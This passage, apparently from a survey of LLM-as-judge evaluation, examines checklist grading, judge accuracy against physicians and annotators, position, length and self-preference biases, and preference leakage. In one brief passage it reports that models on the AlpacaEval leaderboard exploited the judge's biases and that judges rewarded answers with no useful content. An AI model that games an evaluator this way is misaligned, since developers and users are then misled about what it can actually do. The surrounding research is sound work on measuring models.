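Suppose a list has one criterion worth 7 points, one worth 5 and one worth −8. An answer that meets all three, including the harmful one, scores (7 + 5 − 8)/12 = 0.33. The model's overall score is the mean over conversations, limited to between 0 and 1.

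Each criterion also belongs to one of five categories, such as accuracy, completeness or instruction following, so developers can report a separate score for each category. Agnoli and colleagues used the criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, 54.2% of those for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness.

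OpenAI used macro-F1 to measure how well its grader agreed with physicians. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical test, uses the same measure because plain accuracy can mislead when most criteria share one label. Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's check on 3,000 physician-labelled examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians' labels, and physicians scored 0.681 against each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) ran the check with a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 judgments and found 0.698 for the model and 0.672 for physicians.

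The graders therefore did about as well as a physician, but physicians often disagree on this task. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and had pairs of physicians decide which criteria an answer met. The physicians in a pair agreed on 75.6% of the items, with a kappa of 0.51.

The check also covers only the 34 general criteria for which there are physician-labelled examples, while most of the benchmark's criteria each apply to a single conversation. According to *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria and stricter on the general ones. A good result on the general criteria is therefore weak evidence of how a grader performs on the specific ones, and no single correction makes scores from the two graders comparable.

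### How often judges get a single item wrong

In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 3,486 individual checklist items. For each item, the judge received an instruction, an answer from an open model and one requirement, then gave its reasons and a yes or no on whether the answer met the requirement. Judges were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on requirements that the answer met and on those it didn't. A judge that guesses, or always gives the same verdict, scores 50%.

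GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, scored 84.4% on the 2,034 easy items and 56.0% on the 1,452 hard ones. Newer judges varied widely on the hard items:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, hard items |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83.0% |
| o3 | 84.8% |

These figures depend heavily on how Pan and colleagues chose and labelled the items. They started with 20,685 items from existing benchmarks and had four judges (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an experimental DeepSeek-V3.2) go through each checklist in one pass. They dropped every item on which the four agreed. The same judges then assessed the disputed items one at a time, and those on which they now agreed became the easy set, labelled with the unanimous verdict. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1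 reviewed the four judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. Pan and colleagues discarded the items on which these two disagreed and put the others in the hard set, labelled with the verdict the two shared.

Even the easy items are therefore ones that judges had disputed at first, and GPT-4o probably does better than 84% on an ordinary checklist. Because of the selection, each hard item is also one that at least one of the four original judges got wrong, so their average accuracy on these items at that stage could not exceed 75%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were two of the four, which partly explains their low scores.

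The labels are also imperfect. Two people checked 160 items from both sets and agreed with 85% of the labels. In an earlier trial on disputed items, the verdicts of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 matched people's 85.4% of the time. If 15% of the hard labels are wrong and a judge's mistakes are unrelated to those errors, the highest score it could expect is about 85%. Gemini-3-Pro is close to that limit. o3 is too, but its first place means little because it helped produce the labels. Label errors can't explain GPT-4o's 56%, which is little better than guessing on these disputed items.

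Pan and colleagues also compared ways of using a checklist on a sample of the items. GPT-4.1 scored 63.4% when it judged the whole list at once without giving reasons and 82.2% when it judged one item at a time with reasons. Qwen2.5-32B rose from 61.0% to 77.4%. The results for the easy and hard items show where the gain comes from:

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B, easy | Qwen2.5-32B, hard | GPT-4.1, easy | GPT-4.1, hard |
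|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list, no reasons | 66.0% | 49.0% | 69.1% | 50.5% |
| Whole list, reasons | 77.2% | 57.6% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| One item, no reasons | 79.7% | 51.0% | 86.5% | 56.0% |
| One item, reasons | 88.0% | 62.8% | 95.7% | 63.2% |

The gain on the easy items is partly circular, because an item entered that set if judges, including GPT-4.1, disagreed about it when they saw the whole list but agreed when they saw it alone. The hard items give a fairer comparison. On those, showing the judge one item at a time instead of the whole list raised accuracy by only four or five points when the judge gave reasons.

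Giving reasons helped in every row, although it had lowered GPT-4's accuracy in LLMBar's comparisons of whole answers. This may be because a judge with only one requirement to discuss has less opportunity to argue for the more attractive answer. Judging each item separately requires one call per item, and each call includes the full answer again.

The choice of judge can change an assistant's score more than most improvements to the assistant would. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers from one small model on CFBench, a Chinese checklist benchmark. When the judges graded the whole checklist at once without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the constraints as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. When they graded one item at a time and gave reasons, the results ranged from 62% to 74%, which is still too wide a range for comparing scores from different judges.

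### The judge that always says yes

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 instructions with 653 constraints. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the answers, and human annotators marked every constraint "yes" (met), "partial" or "no". Three of them independently labelled a tenth of the instructions and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88.

Seven models served as judges, some of them both with and without reasoning, which made eleven settings. Their accuracy ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. That looks respectable, but 555 of the 653 labels are "yes", 65 are "no" and 33 are "partial". A judge that says "yes" every time, without reading the answer, has an accuracy of

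555 / 653 = 0.85

Only three of the eleven settings beat this figure. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so by about five items.

Macro-F1 exposes the constant judge. For "yes", 85% of its verdicts are correct and it finds every actual case, so its F1 is 2 × 0.85 × 1 / (0.85 + 1) = 0.92. The judge never says "no" or "partial", so its F1 for each of those is zero, and the average is

(0.92 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.31

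The real judges scored between 0.44 and 0.64, so all of them did find some of the violations.

Accuracy and macro-F1 can rank judges in opposite orders. Qwen3.5-4B had an accuracy of 0.853 and a macro-F1 of 0.529, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had 0.828 and 0.637. When 85% of the constraints are met, a judge that rarely reports violations makes few mistakes, while one that looks hard for them loses accuracy with every false alarm. The judge that always says "yes" would give every assistant a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the better choice here for a developer who wants to know what an assistant gets wrong, despite its lower accuracy.

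A judge's accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with that of a judge that always gives the same answer. This also applies to GPT-4's 89% accuracy on InFoBench. GPT-4 judged that the six models Qin and colleagues later tested met between 78% and 89% of the items, so always answering "yes" might have been nearly as accurate.

Macro-F1 also has a weakness in this test, because a third of it depends on just 33 "partial" labels, the category most open to dispute. Most judges called these cases "yes" more often than "partial". The judges also saw the whole checklist at once, so some might do better with one item at a time.

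### Changing verdicts and changing reasons

Lee and colleagues also ran each judge five times on the same prompts at temperature 1, where a model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of the constraints, and Llama 3.2 3B did so on 35.4%. The other commercial judges did so on 5% to 15%.

A judge can be more consistent without being better. The constant judge, for example, never changes its verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 14.1% of the constraints with reasoning, up from 2.9% without it, but its accuracy and macro-F1 both rose slightly.

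Verdicts also change for reasons other than randomness. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, reordering or reformatting the grading prompt changed 2.9% to 10.5% of verdicts. Rewording the answer without affecting which constraints it met changed 3.6% to 7.5%. For most judges, these changes turned right verdicts into wrong ones about as often as the reverse, so they largely cancel out in a total. Zhou and Shbita (2026) report in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* that judging the same answers repeatedly moves scores on ComplexBench, another checklist benchmark, by up to 2%.

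A judge can also keep the same verdict while changing its reasons. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested this with 320 performance reviews and career statements that four models wrote from invented employee profiles. The same four models then judged every text 90 times at temperature 0. Repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average.

A program compared the reasons by extracting the number, quotation or claim behind each verdict and grouping those that matched. Stability is the share of runs in the largest group. It was 99% for an item about a specific phrase but 19% for a limit of 200 words. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next for the same text, yet reach the same verdict. Because a text has only one word count, at most about a fifth of the counts can have been right.

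Such errors are harmless when a text is far below the limit, but they can change the verdict when it is close. Shergadwala recommends using a program to check anything countable.

Reasons for verdicts on tone and style were also unstable, and the largest group contained between 35% and 83% of runs. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a judge that calls a text action-oriented can cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in another and be right both times. The study measures only whether judges repeat themselves, not whether they are correct. Even so, a developer who reads one explanation to learn why an answer failed may see a reason that the judge would not give again.

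### What a checklist leaves out

Even a judge that marked every item correctly would miss requirements that nobody wrote down. InFoBench covers what the instruction explicitly asks for, and Qin and colleagues say that it leaves out truthfulness and harmlessness. A physician's list can cover more than the instruction asks for, but only what the physician foresees. Agnoli and colleagues found that when the list named a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of Google's summaries contained it. An equally harmful claim that no physician expected would not have lowered a summary's score.

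Checklists also reflect the assumptions of the people who write them. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models' answers with two Japanese versions of the same HealthBench criteria, one translated by machine and one adapted by physicians. For instance, the adapted version gives Japan's emergency number, 119, and follows Japanese guidelines on blood pressure. The two versions ranked the models similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82, but verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated its work. Some criteria penalised good advice, which the rankings alone would not have shown.

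Another gap is that InFoBench weights all items equally, although people consider some more important than others. In *TOWER*, Ziems, Zhang and Jiang (2024) asked four students to rank each instruction's items by importance. The students' rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.74 with each other and none with equal weighting. When GPT-4 Turbo scored each item's importance from 1 to 5, its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the students' rankings. The correlation was 0.72 when it instead arranged the items in a tree, with the main task at the root and the details below it, and an item at level L had the weight 1/L.

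In the antibiotics request, the explanation is the main task and gets a weight of 1, while the three constraints get 0.5 each. Suppose an answer has three bullets, names no drug and suits a child, but is about brushing teeth. With equal weights, it scores 0.75, the same as the textbook answer. With tree weights, it scores 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 and the textbook answer scores 2/2.5 = 0.8. The tree weights also moved GPT-3.5 Turbo ahead of Claude 2.1, as GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 79.6 to 81.9 and Claude 2.1 fell from 80.0 to 76.4.

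No single set of weights suits everyone, though. The three-bullet limit matters more to the teacher with the worksheet than to the parent at bedtime. In HealthBench, physicians set the weights, and they can at least judge which omissions are dangerous. The weights matter because models may fail on the most important items. Hisada and colleagues cite a study of 184 clinician-written criteria in which models most often failed the ones with the highest weights.

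An expert who divides an instruction into checklist items also sets, perhaps unintentionally, how much each part of it counts. One InFoBench instruction asks for ten hotel reviews followed by a two-sentence summary. Three of its eight items concern the summary: whether there is one, whether it has two sentences and whether it captures the main points. An answer without a summary fails all three, while an answer in which every review is too long fails only one item.

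Adding up the checklist items can also hide a real change. Zhou and Shbita describe an attempt to improve how Llama 3.1-8B turns written descriptions into diagrams. A new prompt raised the logic score from 67.7 to 80.6, but the combined score fell, probably because the model did worse on other criteria such as completeness. A developer who looked only at the combined score would have rejected the prompt without learning that it improved the logic.

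Finally, a list of requirements doesn't measure the quality of the whole. If the castle answer lost one bullet and the word "penicillin", it would meet all four items and tie with the plain answer, although many readers would enjoy the castle answer more. The checklist could include an item on whether the answer is engaging, but that brings back the broad sort of question it was meant to avoid. Judges can be less accurate on such questions. In the test by Pan and colleagues, o3-mini was right on 89% of the items about quantities and 75% of those about general quality, such as whether every sentence is clear. HealthBench has criteria for communication, but they apply only to one reply at the end of a fixed conversation.

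## Experiments that change an answer's style, length or position

Comparing a judge's grades with human labels shows how often the judge is wrong, but not what misled it. To find that out, researchers change one feature of an answer and have the judge grade it again. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) uses some edits that damage the answer, which should change the verdict, and others that alter only the layout, wording or length, which should leave it the same. For example, adding a fourth bullet to the plain answer should lower its grade for instruction following, but putting the word "viruses" in bold should not.

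Harmless edits can expose an error without any human labels. As Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, point out, swapping the order of two answers can't change which one is better. If the verdict changes, it must be wrong in at least one of the two orders. (If it doesn't change, it may still be wrong both times.)

It is hard to make sure that an edit changes only what it is supposed to. A longer version of an answer may contain an extra fact or an extra mistake. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), people compared 500 edited answers with the originals to check for distorted facts, broken reasoning and missing points. A judge's ordinary inconsistency can also be mistaken for an effect of the edit. On two of Dev and colleagues' three sets of written answers, judges did worse after changes to blank lines, spaces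 or indentation than after paraphrasing. But on one of those sets, school essays graded from 1 to 6, they gave unedited copies the expected grade only 37.5% of the time. With about ten essays per test, nobody can tell how much of the error came from the layout.

### Making answers wrong, short or rude

Feuer and colleagues report the starkest results. They took answers to the Arena-Hard prompts from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and altered all of them in four ways. For one set, the researchers made each answer wrong by changing one salient fact, for instance by saying that something never holds when the original said that it always does. GPT-4o mini wrote the other three sets, one bland and repetitive, one as short as possible, and one sarcastic, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. It also served as the judge.

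| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One salient fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

The drops are relative to the original score. A model that started with 40 points would score about 35 if every answer contained a wrong fact, but less than 2 if the answers had a sarcastic tone.

The four edits were not equally severe, so these results are less strange than they look. In the paper's example, the wrong fact is one bullet about data formats in a long plan for building a chatbot, and a human reader might well miss it. The sarcasm runs through the whole plan. The rewriting prompt specified a rude, jeering tone that would annoy the reader, while the judge's instructions called for a friendly one, so the lower score was reasonable. The prompt for short answers also removed helpful tips and code comments,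 so part of the 63% may be a fair penalty for lost content. The result for wrong facts is harder to excuse, because a developer who relied on this score would barely notice an assistant that got something important wrong in every answer.

Feuer and colleagues also had four judges compare answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the tested models, these were the average Pearson correlations between the score for each criterion and the overall score:

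| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness, including following the prompt's instructions | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The overall score was therefore almost the same as the style score. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdict, because a judge that prefers an answer for other reasons may also grade its style more generously. Style was also the last criterion in the prompt before the overall verdict, which may have brought the two scores closer. A factor analysis confirms that the grades overlapped. The rewriting experiment is better evidence of cause and effect.

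To make a model's answers look more authoritative, Feuer and colleagues added references to them. The model's score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

### Whether newer judges notice errors

All of those judges date from 2023 and 2024. The closest counterpart with newer ones is Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They had GPT-4o expand the known answers to questions in medicine, law, science and other fields into short explanations, and write a flawed version of each. The flaw was an invented fact, a reversed piece of logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. On the full set of 2,092 questions, most judges scored above 90% on most measures, so the researchers also built a harder set of 139 with the help of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are some of the results on the harder set:

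| Judge | Spots an invented fact | Spots a missing qualification | Right in both orders, all flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 37% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 38% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 57% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 37% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 52% | 39% |

Guessing would score 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the third. GPT-4o mini, the judge in the rewriting experiment, did much worse than guessing on invented facts, so the fall of only 13% probably reflects that model more than judges in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would likely have lowered its scores more for the wrong facts.

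The improvement doesn't extend to omissions. No judge did clearly better than chance on missing qualifications, although that column covers only 30 questions and its margins of error are about 15 points either way. This is worrying for measuring instruction following, because assistants often fail by leaving out something the user asked for.

Style doesn't explain all of a judge's mistakes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 pieces of mathematics by real students that a judge had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format with the reasoning unchanged. The judge still badly misgraded 89% of them, apparently because of how the students reasoned rather than how they wrote.

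### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. One plausible explanation is that a judge chooses by position when it has to pick between two answers it rates about equally. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality.

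Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, all to about the same length. Four judges then compared the summaries in both orders, without the option of a tie. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position in both orders, and so reversed its preference, on as few as 24% of the pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on up to 53%. A judge choosing at random would reverse its preference on 50% of the pairs, but would favour the two positions equally. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first position in both orders about 52 times as often as it picked the second in both.

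In seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came at the top and the second when it came at the bottom. The pairs that produced reversals were hardly more alike than the others, but the summaries in nearly all pairs were close to paraphrases of each other. These results are consistent with judges falling back on position when summaries are similar, but do not prove it.

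Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the position bias of 21 judges on MT-Bench answers, with built-in reasoning switched off. They showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time, and recorded how far each judge's rate was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore chose one of the positions 69% of the time. Despite this bias, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when it repeated the same comparisons, with a reliability of 0.992.

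A small average lean can also hide many reversals, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o mini had a lean of only 0.047 but changed 13% of its verdicts when the order changed. On JudgeBench, a harder test in which one answer is objectively correct, it changed 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a smaller share of their verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also reports fewer reversals among more accurate judges. On LLMBar's pairs, the rate was 32% for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and between 12% and 15% for MiniMax's models.

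A model's bias can differ considerably between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest lean of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries on which Haiku's two verdicts conflicted. Haiku chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first both times in only one. A developer therefore needs to measure the bias on the task and with the prompt that the judge will use.

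The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose that a judge would prefer answer A with probability p if position didn't matter, and that coming first adds b to an answer's chances. The average over the two orders is then

((p + b) + (p − b)) / 2 = p

With p = 0.55 and b = 0.2, the judge prefers A 75% of the time when A comes first and 35% of the time when A comes second. The average of the two is 55%, which is correct.

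Averaging the verdicts from both orders removes position bias, but if a judge always picks the first answer, every pair ends in a tie and the result doesn't show which model is better. Using both orders also doubles the number of judgments. AlpacaEval instead judges each pair once, in random order, so that the bias evens out over many prompts. Feuer and colleagues found that dropping the second order had very little effect on Arena-Hard's results. But a developer who wants to trust the verdict on a single answer needs both orders.

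Another option is to let the judge declare a tie. Zarei and colleagues combined this with a prompt that asks the judge to assess the summaries on separate criteria before choosing. Disagreement between verdicts in the two orders fell by 44% to 65%, depending on the judge and layout. Pointwise grading avoids the effect of answer order, but the order in which the prompt lists the grades may also matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a remedy that rotates the list so that each grade appears equally often in each position.

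### Length

Longer answers often include more of what the user needs, so a judge's preference for them is partly justified. Length bias means preferring a longer answer even when the extra words add nothing.

Dubois and colleagues showed that a developer could easily raise a model's win rate on AlpacaEval by prompting it for more detail. They told models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with the baseline model's ordinary answers. Against its own ordinary answers, the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a win rate of 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% with its normal prompt to 24.4% with the detailed one, which put it well ahead of a version of GPT-4 that had been level with it.

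Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had the same length. They fit this formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers m) = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

Here logistic(u) is 1 / (1 + e^−u), the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The difference θ_m − θ_b is the advantage of the tested model m over the baseline b. In the next term, d is the length of m's answer minus that of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the weight that length has for this model. The function tanh levels off, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The last term allows for the difficulty of instruction x, γ_x, which may affect the two models differently. To correct the score, they delete the length term and average what is left:

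corrected win rate = 100 × mean over x of logistic(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

For example, suppose two models are equally good, φ is 1, and m's answer is one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the judge prefers m with probability logistic(0.76), or 68%. Without the length term, the probability is 50%.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. Claude 3 Opus, which writes fairly short answers, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking increased from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Like Arena's style correction, the formula may remove credit that a longer answer deserves.

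Evidence conflicts on whether newer judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has become much smaller, at least with their one grading prompt. But in Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer of two summaries won 74% of the time, although winners averaged only 13 or 14 words longer.

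Neither figure isolates the bias. Longer summaries may have won because they contained more information. Even an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation if the longer answers on MT-Bench were better on average, so a value near zero for every judge is surprising and not necessarily reassuring.

Padding an answer on purpose is a better test. Yang and colleagues added the same harmless text to LLMBar answers, and their measure of the resulting bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for MiniMax's. Li, Liu and colleagues doubled the length of the flawed answers. On 245 difficult questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the sound answer both before and after the padding 85% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4o and 11% for GPT-4o mini. The researchers had chosen these questions because at least one judge got them wrong, which exaggerates the weaker judges' failings.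 Still, the best recent judges seem much less swayed by padding than the judges of 2024. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no such bias in one of its four judges.

Zarei and colleagues removed most of the length difference between summaries by having the model rewrite each one until its word count, checked by a program, was within 10% of the target. The longer summary then won 57% of the time instead of 74%. This works for comparing summaries of a fixed length, but a developer testing an assistant usually can't rewrite its answers, because keeping to a length is part of the assistant's task. Before any rewriting, GPT-OSS-120b had met the target in 60% of its summaries and GLM-4.5-Air in only 7%.

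### Self-preference and preference leakage

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models, beyond their merit. It can affect rankings because developers often use a strong model as the judge and also want to rank that model. One explanation is that judges favour familiar text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier research in which judges preferred text that was more predictable to them, measured by a higher log-likelihood. A model's own writing is naturally predictable to it.

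A judge may give its own answers higher grades because it favors them or because they are better. Researchers have found several ways to separate these explanations. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference by subtracting a more trustworthy grade, which it calls the gold judgment, from the judge's grade for its own answer. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8 on average and another model's answers 6, while the gold grade for its own answers averages 7.5. The gap between the models is 2 points, but only half a point of it is self-preference.

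*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks at questions that the judge itself answered wrongly. A judge may choose its own wrong answer just because the question is too hard for it, so the paper compares this with how the judge treats a wrong answer from a model of similar ability:

self-preference = P(judge prefers its own wrong answer) − P(judge prefers the similar model's wrong answer)

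If the probabilities are 40% and 35%, only 5 points are self-preference, and the other 35 are ordinary errors.

With controls of this kind, the bias often shrinks and sometimes disappears. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference on average across ten judges after allowing for quality. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections much higher grades than other models' selections, but nearly all the other judges also ranked those selections among the best. The judges varied a good deal, so individual judges may still have favoured their own selections. Zarei and colleagues likewise found that GPT-OSS-120b did not favour its own summaries more than the other judges did.

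Other work still finds a preference for related models. In *AgentLens* (2026), two frontier models judged the same pairs of coding agents, with one agent in each pair from each judge's family. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. Because both saw the same work, its quality can't explain the disagreement. Each judge preferred its own family's agent in 18% of comparisons and the other family's in 5%. Without family bias, these two figures should have been about equal. Both judges preferred the same agent on average, so the bias affected close calls but not the final result. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), researchers have also found family preference in grading with rubrics, so using a checklist doesn't fully prevent it.

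One remedy is to use a judge from a family that isn't in the comparison, or a panel from several families so that their biases toward their own families partly cancel. The verdicts of a mixed panel still aren't independent. Yang and colleagues found that such panels did worse than they would have if their members' errors were unrelated, which agrees with PRIMEAPE's panel results.

A judge from another company may also be related to the tested model less visibly, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students"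 against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

Write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to judge i's student. The excess that judge i gives its own student, compared with the average of the two judges, is

(WR(i, i) − A) / A, where A = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

The leakage score is the mean of this excess across the two judges. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%. Both judges grade the same answers, so a student that is simply better doesn't raise the score.

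Leakage scores ranged from 18.4% to 37.1% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 13.1% to 25.4% for Llama and Gemini. There was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama, with scores from −1.5% to 2.3%, perhaps because these two judges have similar preferences. The effect was largest in the smallest student models, and it grew with the share of the judge's text in the training data. All three judges are from 2024, and newer ones may differ. But the problem is hard to rule out, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

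### When a taste shared with people is a defence

People also like long, well-formatted answers, as the votes in Huang and colleagues' study showed. Dubois and colleagues explain that AlpacaEval at first did not correct for length because the people who labelled its data had similar preferences. If a judge is meant to predict votes, sharing the voters' preferences helps. The same defence applies to some of the penalty for sarcasm, since most people who ask for help don't want to be mocked.

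The defence works only if the judge's preference for longer answers is about as strong as people's. On AlpacaEval it was probably stronger, because the ranking moved closer to Arena's when Dubois and colleagues controlled for length. They also report that models on the leaderboard had exploited the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people. LM judges have even given high scores to answers with no useful content.

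Whether people share the judge's taste is irrelevant to measuring instruction following. The castle answer has four bullets whether or not readers like it. Length matters only if the request sets a limit or the task needs the detail, and when there is a limit, the longer answer is more likely to break it.

In training experiments by Feuer and colleagues, two models gained higher scores from a language-model judge, but there is no good evidence that either became better at following instructions. They trained a small model further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its score on Arena-Hard, which uses such a judge, rose from 18.0 to 40.8. On instruction-following tests with objective scoring, it went from 36.6 to 38.5, with a margin of error of 3.4 points on each figure, and its knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. A second model gained 4.6 points on Arena-Hard while its instruction-following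 score dropped by 2, again within the margin of error.

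## Statistical analyses of judge scores

Researchers can also find faults in a judge without editing any answers, by analysing scores it has already given. From the scores alone, they can tell whether the judge treats its criteria as separate standards. With some human labels, they can also tell how far the judge's mistakes distort a comparison between two assistants and how much of that distortion a developer can remove.

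### Whether the criteria are distinct

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) analysed the scores of four judges on Arena-Hard. The judges graded answers on the same five criteria as in Feuer's earlier study, including correctness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Correctness again included following instructions, so a sound judge should rate the castle answer high for style and low for correctness.

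One of their two diagnostics tests whether the overall verdict follows from the scores for the criteria. They turn each verdict into a number from 1 to 5 and fit the formula

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall score, f₁ to f₅ are the scores for the five criteria, each β is a weight that the fit chooses, and ε is whatever remains. Another version adds squares and products of the scores in case the criteria interact. The better fit gives R², the share of the variance in overall scores that the criteria explain. The rest is unexplained:

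| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Even a sensible judge would leave some variance unexplained. The grading prompt instructs the judge to decide how much each criterion matters for the task, while the formula gives a criterion the same weight on all 500 prompts. A judge that gives most weight to correctness in a maths problem and to style in a poem would therefore fit the formula badly. Formatting may also contribute. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote 13% to 21% of its scores in a form that the researchers' software could not read and recorded as ties, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o mini. But these two causes seem unlikely to account for an unexplained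 share of 90%, especially as GPT-4o mini had the same prompt and left only 26% unexplained.

The other diagnostic tests whether the judges' scores distinguish between the criteria. Feuer and colleagues average three standard measures from psychology. Cronbach's alpha is high when a criterion's scores are consistent from question to question. The cross-loading ratio comes from a factor analysis and is high when each criterion mainly reflects a factor of its own. The third measure compares the correlations between different criteria with those within a single criterion. The simplest evidence that the judges barely distinguished between the criteria is the rank correlation between pairs of criteria. Averaged across the four judges, it was above 0.93 for most pairs.

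The high correlations between criteria don't prove that the judges confuse them. Good models may really be good at everything, and as with knowledge tests and votes, general ability alone could produce correlations this high. This is especially plausible here because the models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Any fair grader would put OPT-125M near the bottom for correctness, completeness and style. Feuer and colleagues also had judges score one criterion at a time. The scores changed a great deal but the order of the models mostly didn't, which could happen whether the judges confuse the criteria or the better models are better on all of them.

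Testing a judge on answers that are good on one criterion and bad on another would show whether it scores the two separately. The rewritten answers in the earlier style experiments come closer to this kind of test. Until a developer has run one, a judge's separate score for correctness is weak evidence about instruction following in particular.

### What a ranking hides

Arena-Hard converts its verdicts into a Bradley-Terry ranking and counts a strong preference three times as much as a weak one. After this conversion, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall scores. Feuer and colleagues conclude that Elo-style ranking hides the disorder in the verdicts and makes the results look more stable than they are.

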